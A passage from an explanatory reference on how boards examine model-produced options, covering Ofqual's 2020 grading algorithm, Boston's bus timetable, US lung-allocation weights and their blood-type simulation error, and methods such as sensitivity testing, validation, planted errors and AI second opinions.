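Scotland had used a similar method, and on 11 August its government responded to protests by returning to teachers' grades. That morning Williamson raised three options with Ofqual. It could issue teachers' grades, allow individual appeals, or let students replace a calculated grade with a higher one from a mock (practice) exam. Members objected that schools ran mocks in different ways and that some students had never taken one. They suggested a fourth option for that year only, unregulated qualifications based on teachers' assessments, according to Ofqual's *Board Briefing* (2020).

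The board met again that evening and learned that Williamson had rejected its suggestion. His department had instead drafted a press statement about a "triple lock", under which students could keep their calculated grade, appeal to receive their mock result or sit an exam in the autumn. According to Ofqual's minutes, the media were already reporting the plan while members were discussing it. At that point, members still preferred creating a new ground for appeal over issuing teachers' grades.

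A-level results came out on 13 August. The next day, Ofqual's board met to consider a formal direction from Williamson on mock appeals, and adjourned for half an hour so that members could read the report and legal advice. They thought following the direction would probably make grades less valid overall, but that refusing could further damage public confidence. They agreed to implement it, but not to let any appeal raise a grade above the teacher's, according to Ofqual's minutes of 14 August.

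Ofqual published this policy on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Taylor told MPs that Williamson's office had agreed to it, but that Williamson phoned him that evening to ask the board to reconsider. The board met late that night, and Ofqual took the policy down.

Members met three times on Sunday. According to Ofqual, they voted at 1 p.m. to remove the limit and told Taylor to discuss teachers' grades with Williamson, because they thought these grades were becoming inevitable. By 5 p.m. Williamson wanted mock appeals with the limit after all. Two of the four exam boards had written to warn that they might not be able to deliver such appeals. Members now preferred teachers' grades, but decided to reissue the mock policy while Taylor wrote to Williamson. Three abstained and Collier voted against. Ofqual's minutes record that everyone found it extremely uncomfortable to decide such matters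 "without papers in support".

The final meeting began at 9.30 p.m. and took 38 minutes. The board agreed to give each student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. According to Ofqual, it weighed the damage to standards against public confidence, the likely number of appeals and the unfairness to students who had no mock result. The decision was rushed by normal board standards, but members had been arguing about the same options for five days. The meeting that led to the 17 June approval was much calmer, and its minutes record far less disagreement.

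### What later inquiries heard and found

Taylor told MPs that the basic error had been to think the public would ever accept grades awarded in this way. He gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss the grade and could see that their own exam performance was the reason. In 2020, the model and the ranking had to select the 200, each of whom could reasonably say they would probably have got an A.

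The usual measure of accuracy partly hid this problem. Meadows said that on average 98% of A-level results were accurate to within one grade, well above a benchmark of 90%. But a B is also within one grade for a student who needs an A for a university place.

The equality figures also depended on whether final grades were compared with teachers' grades or with earlier years' results. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, cited government data showing that standardisation had reduced the proportion of poorer students with grades of C and above by 10.42 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for better-off students. Meadows replied that students' final grades were what mattered, and that the gaps between groups were much like those in earlier years. So a board could see a reassuring equality analysis while poorer students were losing more of the grades their teachers had given them.

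In 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the models used across the UK in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. It concluded that the exam regulators had worked with integrity on a task in which public confidence was always going to be very hard to win, but that they could have done more to test whether the public would accept the method and to explain its limits. These conclusions are about the organisations as a whole, and don't show how well the Ofqual board reviewed the model. The BBC reported that Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, later told the Covid inquiry that the algorithm had not worked, but this was testimony and not a finding by the inquiry.

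### Whether the board missed the flaw or had no option left

Members of Ofqual's board knew that the model would give unreliable grades to some students who were outliers. They said so at the meeting on 4 August and let the results go ahead, so the minutes can't be read as showing that the board missed this problem.

Ofqual's board may have learned about individual outliers too late to change the method. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual was examining anomalies throughout June, but the minutes of 3 and 17 June don't mention individual outliers. *Revealed*, Whittaker's article in the education newspaper Schools Week, dates the board's first discussion of them to 29 July, though redactions could hide an earlier one. A question in May about the top student at a school with weak past results would have exposed the problem without requiring any data.

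The board was also slow to see that the public would reject the grades. It expected criticism, but in July it planned to reassure the public. When the government cancelled exams, officials had hoped that disappointed students could sit exams in the autumn and start university in January. Taylor said that by July this was no longer a reasonable alternative. No published part of the July minutes shows members asking whether the model was still acceptable without that option.

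The other reading is that members saw the flaw but had no acceptable option left. Swan supported this when she told MPs that the lack of an alternative had been "the problem throughout". By August nobody could hold exams, and Williamson had ruled out a different kind of certificate. Meadows estimated that about 0.2% of results were potentially anomalous. If that rate applied to all 5.3 million grades the exam boards had collected, about 10,600 results would have needed checking. At 15 minutes each, that would have taken 2,650 hours, or a working week for 66 people. Ofqual could perhaps have found the people, but they would also have needed evidence from schools on each student and a rule for deciding each case.

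The board objected to such a rule because members thought any cut-off for outliers would be arbitrary. That objection is less convincing given that they had already approved cut-offs of 5 and 15 students in a school and 100 in a subject, which a student in a group of 16 could also reasonably call arbitrary. However, those cut-offs depended on how much data the model had, whereas a rule for outliers would pick out particular students and raise their grades, which might have been harder to defend in court. The legal advice could settle this point, but it is redacted.

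Teachers' grades were also available from June. On 16 August the board adopted them with no new evidence that they were accurate. By then public opinion had changed, as had the risk that appeals would overwhelm the exam boards and Williamson's willingness to cooperate. The board probably could not have chosen teachers' grades in early August, when Williamson still wanted results in line with earlier years. But if members had been convinced that the model's grades would not command public confidence, they could have argued that the direction contradicted one of Ofqual's statutory duties.

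Each reading fits a different part of the summer. In May and June the board could still have changed the method, and its minutes show no discussion of individual outliers. By August it understood the problem but had few options. The minister had ruled some out in March, and it was too late for others. The board's own choices also made an early warning from outside less likely. It had decided not to consult the public on the final details, and Ofqual withheld the full method until results day. Ofqual told the committee in a letter that publishing it earlier might have let students work out their results, or wrongly believe that they had. Halfon said the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help but found Ofqual's conditions too strict, although one of the society's members did serve on the expert group.

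### Boston's vote and Boston's timetable

The mayor appoints all seven members of Boston's school committee. The district saves money by staggering start times, so that one bus can serve schools that start at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30. High schools tended to start early, although medical research suggests that this is bad for teenagers' sleep and health.

In *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe software they wrote to plan bus routes and start times together. Their routing program had already let Boston's school district run 50 fewer buses and save $5 million a year. Choosing start times is harder because a change at one school affects which buses are free for others. With only three possible times and about 125 schools, there are more than 10⁵⁹ possible timetables.

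In December 2017 Boston's school committee unanimously approved a policy that set goals, such as later starts for older students, earlier finishes for younger ones, attention to children with special needs, and lower spending on buses so that the money could go back to schools. The committee did not vote on start times for individual schools. District staff used the software to turn the goals into a timetable, which they published within days of the vote.

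The timetable would have achieved much of what the policy required. Bertsimas and colleagues report that it would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. But most schools would have had to change their start and finish times, and some elementary schools would have started at 7.15 a.m. and finished in the early afternoon. Parents protested at public meetings and signed petitions. Some could not collect a child in the early afternoon, and others thought 7.15 was too early for young children to start. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable.

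The designers say the software helped the district explore trade-offs that officials had previously guessed at. No timetable could have pleased everyone, they argue, because families disagreed about the best time, even within the same school. They also say the old timetable was unfair, because the most popular times had gone disproportionately to schools with more white students. The new timetable would have spread those times more evenly. On this account, the protests preserved an arrangement that benefited the families most able to make themselves heard.

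Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then head of MIT's Media Lab, blamed the officials more than the software in a *Boston Globe* article, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017). They argued that officials had chosen the goals and should have involved the public more in choosing them. After speaking to the designers, Ito came to accept that the new timetable would have been fairer in important ways, as he wrote in *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* (2018). He still thought families should have had more say in how the system weighed their interests.

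These accounts mostly agree about what the software did but differ over whether a fairer result on average justifies a large, sudden loss for some families. The policy's main goals did not settle this, because none limited how far a single school's start time could move. The committee had in effect approved an objective before seeing which families would be worse off.

Members could have predicted part of the problem without mathematics. If the district started high schools later and still wanted each bus to make several trips, other schools would have to take the early slots. A member who asked which ones might have learned that they were elementary schools. Members could also have asked for a trial timetable before they voted.

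### How the two bodies do on the four-part test

The table applies this reference's four conditions for examining an option set. It covers only the public record, which is much fuller for Ofqual than for Boston.

| Could the body do this? | Ofqual's board | Boston's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Name the assumptions that mattered | Largely. Members discussed relying on past results and chose to ignore trends. | Unclear. The vote was on goals, before the public saw a timetable. |
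| Say which options never reached it, and why | Partly. Members knew what the minister had ruled out, but the minutes don't list the 11 or 12 approaches that staff tested. | No sign that it could. The software had searched only a fraction of the possible timetables. |
| Say what the preferred option gave up | Yes for outliers, but only from late July. | Only in general terms. Members had no list of the schools that would lose most. |
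| Send the options back | Yes in June. By August only with difficulty, because of the deadline and the minister. | Yes before the vote. The committee did not vote on the timetable itself. |

Ofqual's board does fairly well on the test. By 4 August its members could have given reasonable answers to most of the questions, yet the grades lasted only four days. This exposes a weakness in the test, which doesn't measure when a body could answer, although timing made most of the difference for Ofqual. If a board learns only a fortnight before a fixed deadline what its preferred option sacrifices, it can do much less with that knowledge than a board that learns in time to choose another method.

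Boston is a problem for the advice that a body has most influence if it sets goals before staff generate any options. The committee did that, but a member can support later starts for teenagers and still object when a particular elementary school has to open at 7.15. A second vote, on the timetable, would have let members send it back before families saw it. That vote might also have failed, because the families who benefited from the old times would still have opposed the change.

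## Techniques for showing what was assumed and left out

Ofqual's board and Boston's school committee might both have decided differently if they had seen earlier who would lose. Analysts have several techniques for showing a governing body which assumptions matter and which options are missing. Most take more of the staff's time than the members', but hardly anyone has tested whether they change what boards decide. The most complete record of a body using one comes from the US organ-transplant network. The network could see the trade-offs when it chose new rules for sharing donated lungs, but it still had to correct the rules within seven months of introducing them.

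### Finding the assumption that changes the ranking

A sensitivity test changes an input to a model and shows how the result changes. A common version raises and lowers each cost by a fixed percentage, such as 10%, and checks whether the recommended plan still ranks first. This may reassure members more than it should, because a cost could easily be wrong by 30%. A more useful test finds how wrong an assumption would have to be for another plan to rank first. Members can then judge whether an error of that size is likely, which takes knowledge of the district but no mathematics.

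Suppose the school district gives savings a weight of 0.6, plan A scores 6.8 and plan C scores 5.2, and the board pack contains only these two plans. A member asks whether the savings allow for the extra buses that A and its close variants would need, and learns that they don't. A's total is 0.6*s* + 0.8, where *s* is its savings score, so it falls to C's 5.2 when *s* drops from 10 to about 7.3. If each point stands for $1 million a year, A stays ahead of C unless the buses cost more than about $2.7 million a year. Someone who knows what the district pays for buses can judge whether they might cost that much.

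However, the weighted scoring had already left plan B, which scores 5.5, off the shortlist. B overtakes A when the buses cost about $2.2 million. Analysts who test only the shortlist will therefore think A is safer than it is and misidentify its rival, so they should test every undominated plan.

Testing one assumption at a time can also miss combinations that change the result. A still wins if only the cost of the buses changes, to $1.5 million, or if only the weight on savings changes, from 0.6 to 0.55. If both change, C beats A, 5.60 to 5.58.

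The results fit on one page, with a row for each assumption showing the value used, the value at which the ranking changes and the plan that would then come first. A board could probably discuss that page in 15 minutes. It meets the first condition for examining an option set, which is to name the assumptions that would change the ranking. But analysts can only vary assumptions they know they have made. No experiment seems to have compared boards that received such a page with boards that did not.

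### Searching for different plans that score almost as well

Engineers can recover plans like B with a method called "modelling to generate alternatives". Brill, Chang and Hopkins described an early version in 1982, using a land-use planning problem. They reasoned that no model includes everything people care about, so a plan that scores slightly lower may be better once people consider what the model left out.

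The software first finds the best score. Among the plans within a set margin of that score, it then searches for the one that differs most from those it already has. At equal weights, plans A and C tie for the best score, 6, so a 10% margin admits every plan that scores at least 5.4, including plan B at 5.5.

Suppose plan A closes schools 1, 2 and 3, plan B closes 3, 5 and 6, and plan C closes 7, 8 and 9. After finding A, the software looks for a plan that scores at least 5.4 and closes as few of A's three schools as possible, and returns C. It then looks for one that closes as few of those six schools as possible, and returns B. A simple list of high-scoring plans might be less useful, because it could contain only small variations on A.

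The size of the allowance affects which plans the search returns. If the weight on savings is 0.6, the best score is 6.8, and a 10% allowance admits only plans that score at least 6.12. The search returns A and its near-copies, and B reappears only when the allowance is about 20%. Members can help set the allowance by saying how much of the score they would give up for a real choice.

Past decisions suggest that 10% is not generous. Evelina Trutnevyte compared Britain's actual electricity investments from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest path a model could find for the same years. The actual path cost 9% to 23% more, depending on the assumptions. Some of the difference was presumably waste or bad luck, but some may reflect goals that the model left out.

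A board might read a page comparing three plans in a few minutes, but debating them would take longer. The search also covers only plans the model allows, so it will not find one that closes only two schools. Studies of the method mostly seem to show that it finds different plans, and contain little evidence about whether anyone then chose one.

### Written reasons for rejected options

A 2001 EU directive on strategic environmental assessment covers many public plans for land use, transport and water. The authority responsible for a plan must publish a report that assesses reasonable alternatives and outlines why it selected them. After adopting a plan, it must also publish its reasons for choosing that plan over the alternatives. A separate directive on individual projects, such as roads and power stations, requires developers to describe the alternatives they studied and the main reasons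 for their choice.

Courts have enforced these duties. In *Heard v Broadland* (2012), England's High Court found that councils around Norwich had not properly explained why they compared no alternatives to their preferred area for thousands of new homes. It sent part of the plan back. The councils then made the comparison, and in 2014 they adopted a plan that kept the same growth area. This one case can't show whether their first choice was sound or whether they found reasons for an option they already favoured.

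For a school district's model, staff could write the record as a list of rules, with the number of plans each one removed. Keeping the two special-needs schools open removed 100 of the 220 plans, the need for enough places removed 70, and the travel limit removed 36. A plan that breaks two rules counts under whichever rule the software applied first, so the order affects the totals. The list is much more useful if it also gives the best plan each rule removed, because members might accept a two-mile limit in principle but object when they see what it excluded.

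A board could read such a list in a few minutes and learn most of what the second condition requires, namely which options never reached the board and why. The list can't include plans that nobody defined, and a language model doesn't keep one.

### The choice of weights in the US lung-allocation reform

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for offering organs from dead donors to patients. Specialist committees prepare its policies and its board of directors votes on them. The old lung rules sorted patients into 36 classes, partly by distance from the donor's hospital. A patient 249 nautical miles away could rank above a much sicker one 251 nautical miles away. The board decided in 2018 to move towards a single score for each patient, and lungs were the first organ to change.

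*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) sets out the proposal for the board. The score is a weighted sum of nine factors, with a maximum of 100 points. The options were therefore mostly possible weights, although staff and committee members also had to decide how to measure each factor.

The lung committee began by studying the weights implied by the old rules and the weights people wanted. For lungs from adult donors, the old rules implied a weight of 81% for distance and 10% for medical priority. In a separate exercise, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared the factors in pairs. Most groups gave short journeys a low priority and favoured children, patients who are hard to match, and survival before and after a transplant.

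The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses data for the network, then simulated four sets of weights. The weight on efficiency, the factor that favours short journeys, ranged from 6% to 40%, but no set put it between 11% and 40%. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Dimitris Bertsimas, a designer of Boston's school bus software, filled this gap. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, a paper on their method, describes how it combines simulation, machine learning and optimisation to let people explore the best achievable combinations of goals.

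The MIT team plotted deaths against the distance lungs travelled, with each point on the curve representing a different weight on distance. Lowering a high weight prevented many deaths, but going below about 10% brought little further gain, according to the minutes of 25 March published by OPTN (2021). Curves for transport costs and flights flattened at about the same point. Another analysis showed that children's access to transplants stopped improving once the weight for being under 18 passed about 15%. Committee members could see that the 31% weight used in an earlier simulation used up points for almost no benefit.

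On 31 March the committee also used an interactive tool that reordered sample lists of patients as members changed the weights. Members settled on 20% for children, partly because simulations assume that hospitals accept offers they might refuse. They then voted 12–0 to simulate a second group of policies. According to OPTN's minutes, the totals recorded at the meeting added up to 105%. The committee's leaders clarified this on a later call.

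The second round covered six policies. The board's paper compared them all with the old rules, and this table shows three of them.

| Simulated policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Patients who died within two years of a transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs expected to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 | 81.32% |
| Equal weights on survival before and after a transplant, 10% on efficiency (chosen) | 260 | 23.44% | 353 | 79.02% |
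| Equal weights on survival, 20% on efficiency | 280 | 24.08% | 236 | 69.42% |
| Double weight on survival before a transplant, 10% on efficiency | 231 | 23.71% | 345 | 78.17% |

Giving efficiency a weight of 10% instead of 20% avoided 20 simulated deaths on the waiting list but made the median journey 117 miles longer. Of the two 10% policies, the chosen one did better on only one of these four measures. Its rate of deaths after a transplant was 0.27 percentage points lower, but it had 29 more deaths on the waiting list. Miller and Alcorn reported that equal weights gave the best combined survival. A director could have asked how such a small difference outweighed 29 deaths, and would have needed the number of transplants to check the answer.

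Curves and simulations influenced the committee. It had tested efficiency weights as far apart as 6% and 40%, and after seeing the curves it asked for 10%, 15% and 20%. This is the best evidence here that showing people trade-offs changes their decisions, though there was no similar committee that worked without the curves. The members were also specialists who met repeatedly, and few boards have that much expertise or time.

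The board had less time. The explanation of the policy in its paper took up 75 pages, which would take two and a half hours to read at two minutes a page, and the new rules came after that. OPTN's agenda lists the proposal in a session scheduled for 2 to 6 p.m. on 6 December 2021. The board approved it that day, along with several other proposals, according to OPTN's meeting summary.

### The error behind the curves

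Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors, but type O lungs are compatible with every patient. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score removed that priority and gave type O patients some points instead.

On 25 March 2021, committee members worried that type O patients would lose out, because everyone else could also use lungs from type O donors. By contrast, the MIT analysis suggested that giving any weight to biological factors might increase the differences between blood types, so the right weight could be zero. The registry's simulations also predicted more transplants for type O patients under every policy the committee considered. Members kept a small priority for type O, and feared that a larger one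 would be unfair to everyone else.

In lung allocation, blood type had a weight of 5 points out of 100, but a separate scale determined how many of those points each patient received. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains that the scale rose steeply to give the most help to patients who could use very few donors. A director who read only the weights might have assumed that type O patients, who could use half of all donors, got 5 points, when they got 0.455.

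The rules took effect on 9 March 2023. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before to 276 in the three months after, while those for every other blood type rose. Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, though they were still about half of the people waiting. The share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

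Registry staff found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so it predicted extra type O transplants that surgeons would not perform. The live system screened blood types correctly, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from the federal agency that oversees the network.

The committee proposed giving type O patients the full 5 points and allowed two weeks for public comment instead of the usual minimum of 45 days. In minutes published by OPTN (2023), a member said the main concern in the comments seemed to be that type O patients would now get too many points. The board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect five days later.

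Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%) after the score was corrected. They estimated that if the corrected score had applied from the start, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and four to five fewer deaths by late September. Type A patients would have had roughly four more deaths, leaving the total about the same, so the error mainly changed who received lungs and who died.

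The size of the harm is disputed. The network estimated about 35 lost type O transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Lyden and colleagues all work with the registry that ran the faulty simulation, so they are well placed to analyse its data but are not outsiders.

Showing more trade-offs would not have exposed this error, because all the simulations came from the same faulty program. They predicted gains for type O patients under every set of weights, which made the prediction look robust. The MIT curves' apparent agreement was not independent confirmation, because the curves came from an older version of the same family of simulator. The published papers don't establish whether that version had the same fault.

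An accurate prediction of one result didn't guarantee that the others were accurate either. The simulation predicted a median distance of 353 nautical miles under the new rules. The actual figure for the first three months was 344, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, so anyone who checked the model only on distance would have trusted it.

Committee members were right to worry, but they couldn't explain why the model's results differed from what they expected. They could have asked which donors the extra type O lungs came from. Asking would have taken a minute and no programming, and an honest answer would have revealed the fault. When a model's results contradict what experienced members expect, a board should ask for the cases behind the result as well as the average.

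The committee did take one precaution by including transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan, which revealed the problem after four months. This monitoring takes little board time, but it only helps if the decision can be changed. A network can reissue a scoring table in a week, but monitoring would be less useful to a school district that had already sold a building, because the district couldn't easily reopen it.

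Models can also leave out how people respond to new rules. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation is a game, because hospitals and other participants act strategically, and that optimisation often ignores this. Registry staff told the lung committee in 2021 that changes in which offers hospitals accept would be hard to model. Patient registrations with a request for an exception to the standard score rose from 38 to 120 in the first three months of the new score, although some of these requests may simply have come from doctors whose patients it served badly.

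### Independent validation and planted errors

Validators who did not build a model can check its data and code, compare its predictions with real events and look for impossible results. In the lung case, a validator could have counted simulated transplants between incompatible blood types, which should have been close to zero. Financial supervisors already expect banks to validate important models, but many school districts and charities would have to pay extra for this work.

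Validation needs little of a board's time. Members could read a two-page report and spend 20 minutes questioning the validator without management in the room. They should ask what the validator did not check. A validator might confirm that the school model measures average travel correctly without asking whether average travel is the right measure.

Having a different person do the check doesn't make it fully independent. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a preprint on software security, a long-standing engineering standard requires validators to be independent of the developer technically, managerially and financially. Even that degree of independence may not be enough. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people working separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if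 their errors had been unrelated, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases.

Adding known errors to the material and counting how many the reviewers find tests the reviewers rather than the model. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities planted in software, along with 18 real ones that were previously unknown.

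The count also gives a rough estimate of what reviewers miss. If they find six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, they are finding about 60%, so there may be 15 real errors, of which six are still undetected. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but a wrong total is usually easier to plant than a subtle flaw in the definition of access.

A governing body could run the test once a year on papers from an old decision. The company secretary and an analyst would change a figure, reverse a trade-off and remove an option that staff had seriously considered. Removing an option is the most valuable part of the test, because even the best AI reviewers missed the deleted information in Litvak's test of psychology papers. The exercise might take two hours. Members should know it is a rehearsal, since planting errors in papers for a real vote could mislead them and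 damage their trust in staff.

One rehearsal would not measure a board's ability precisely, because members who miss the only option removed may have been unlucky. They could still learn what they forgot to ask. No study seems to have tested such a rehearsal with a governing body, so its effect on later decisions is unknown.

### A second AI to question management's papers

Some advisers want directors to use AI themselves to examine board papers. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, argues that directors who can search the record and test management's assumptions depend less on how managers present information. Larcker and colleagues expect boards to bring in missing information during a meeting instead of waiting for staff to report at the next one. They also expect boards to compare an AI system's recommendations with a consultant's.

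This could help with plan B. A director could give an approved AI tool the pack with plans A and C and ask what kind of plan is missing. The tool might well suggest a compromise, since that is an obvious idea, but it could not check whether the compromise was feasible without access to the district's model. It is therefore probably best used to produce two or three questions for the analyst, who can answer them with the data. Chiang and colleagues' devil's-advocate experiment gives some support for using AI to argue against a recommendation, but its participants were not directors.

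A second AI system that checks the first one's proposals may share its blind spots, and Ghanem gives a formula for how much this weakens the check. Suppose 20% of the first system's proposals have a serious flaw, and the second system misses 30% of flaws on average. If their mistakes were unrelated, 6% of proposals would reach the board with an undetected flaw (0.2 × 0.3). But suppose half the proposals are hard for both systems. On those, the first system introduces a flaw 35% of the time and the second misses 55% of flaws. On the easy half, both rates are 5%. The averages across the two halves are still 20% and 30%, but now 9.75% of proposals reach the board with an undetected flaw.

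Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap with planted errors. In the example, the checker misses 30% of flaws planted independently but about 49% of those the first system makes. The ratio of these rates, about 1.6, measures how much more often the checker misses the first system's flaws. Buying the two systems from different suppliers may not bring the ratio down to 1, because suppliers train their models on much of the same text. Ghanem calls his wider claim about shared failures in software security a hypothesis.

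Confidentiality is a more immediate problem. Board papers may describe a takeover or a closure that staff have not heard about. Goodwin warns that using a public chatbot can expose these papers to the supplier, to hackers or to opponents in a lawsuit. In one copyright case, a US court ordered an AI company to keep chat logs, including conversations users had deleted. The order excluded business customers with certain contracts, which is one reason Goodwin wants directors to use only tools their own company controls.

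Legal advice needs particular care, because disclosing it can destroy the right to keep it secret. In February 2026, one US court held that documents a criminal defendant had produced with a public AI tool were not privileged. Another US court that month protected the queries of a woman who was representing herself, under a separate rule for material prepared for a lawsuit. Directors may also ask fewer awkward questions if they think a court could read every prompt, which would defeat much of the purpose.

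Somebody also has to check the second system's output. Larcker and colleagues point out that AI tools make arithmetical errors and don't always indicate when they lack an answer. They also expect directors to spend more time preparing, and note that this happened at companies that gave directors much more information. If a tool produced 20 objections to a paper, discussing each for ten minutes could take up a whole meeting, even though most might be trivial. Goodwin adds that directors can question an officer or expert, whose advice is backed by professional duties, but a chatbot's answer has no comparable backing.

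Larcker and colleagues expect executives to use AI too, rehearsing for board meetings by asking it for the weakest points in their proposals. That could improve the proposals, or only the executives' answers to directors' questions. If executives and directors use the same model, directors may ask questions that management has already practised answering.

Directors may not be free to ignore these tools for long. Like O'Malley, the law professor whom Bell quoted, Jørgensen and her co-author think AI may raise what courts expect of boards. Jørgensen's firm sells to boards, so it would benefit from such a standard. There is not yet good evidence that a second AI improves boards' decisions, and the case for using one depends mostly on how little directors can learn without help.

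### Setting the criteria beforehand

A governing body could instead agree on the objective, constraints and weights at the start, and leave staff and software to find the plan that satisfies them. Ralph Keeney argued for a version of this in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), urging decision-makers to work out what they value before they consider alternatives. Members are well qualified to say how much a short journey to school matters, but not to compare 220 plans.

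Deciding early also makes it harder to favour a particular school, because a member who doesn't yet know which schools are at risk can't choose a travel limit to protect one of them. The work might take one long meeting, and it shapes every option that follows, whereas a question on the night of the vote may come too late to change anything.

Critics reply that people often don't know how they would trade one goal for another until they see real results. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials can't usefully rank their values in the abstract, and that they choose values and policies together by comparing specific proposals. Someone may sincerely give savings and access equal weight and then discover that no saving justifies a 90-minute bus ride for a six-year-old.

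The lung committee's experience supports the critics on this point. In a survey that asked people to compare factors in pairs, respondents gave previous organ donors a weight of about 12%. The committee settled on 5%, because very few donors later need a lung and the extra points would have had to come from another factor. When a member asked whether the committee could depart from the survey's values, they were told that the survey was only one piece of evidence. Boston's school committee also approved goals that seemed sensible until families saw the resulting start times.

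A body that sets weights but leaves the scales to analysts may decide much less than it thinks. In the same case, a weight of 5 gave type O patients less than half a point. Members who set weights should also ask how many points a typical person or school will get, and what would earn full marks.

Minimum standards may be easier to set than weights. If the school board required at least 5 points for both savings and access, only Plan B would pass, even though no choice of weights selects it. Members can also explain such a rule to parents more easily than a weight of 0.6. But a minimum set without checking the plans' scores can rule out all of them, as a requirement of 6 points on both goals would here.

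A compromise is to set provisional criteria, look at the results and allow one revision. The lung committee did roughly this, over about two years, with public comment before the final vote. A school board might manage it in two meetings a month apart. It should publish the original criteria and give a written reason for each change, because otherwise members could adjust the weights until their own neighbourhood's school stayed open. The first meeting is also the easiest time to question the brief, including why three schools have to close.
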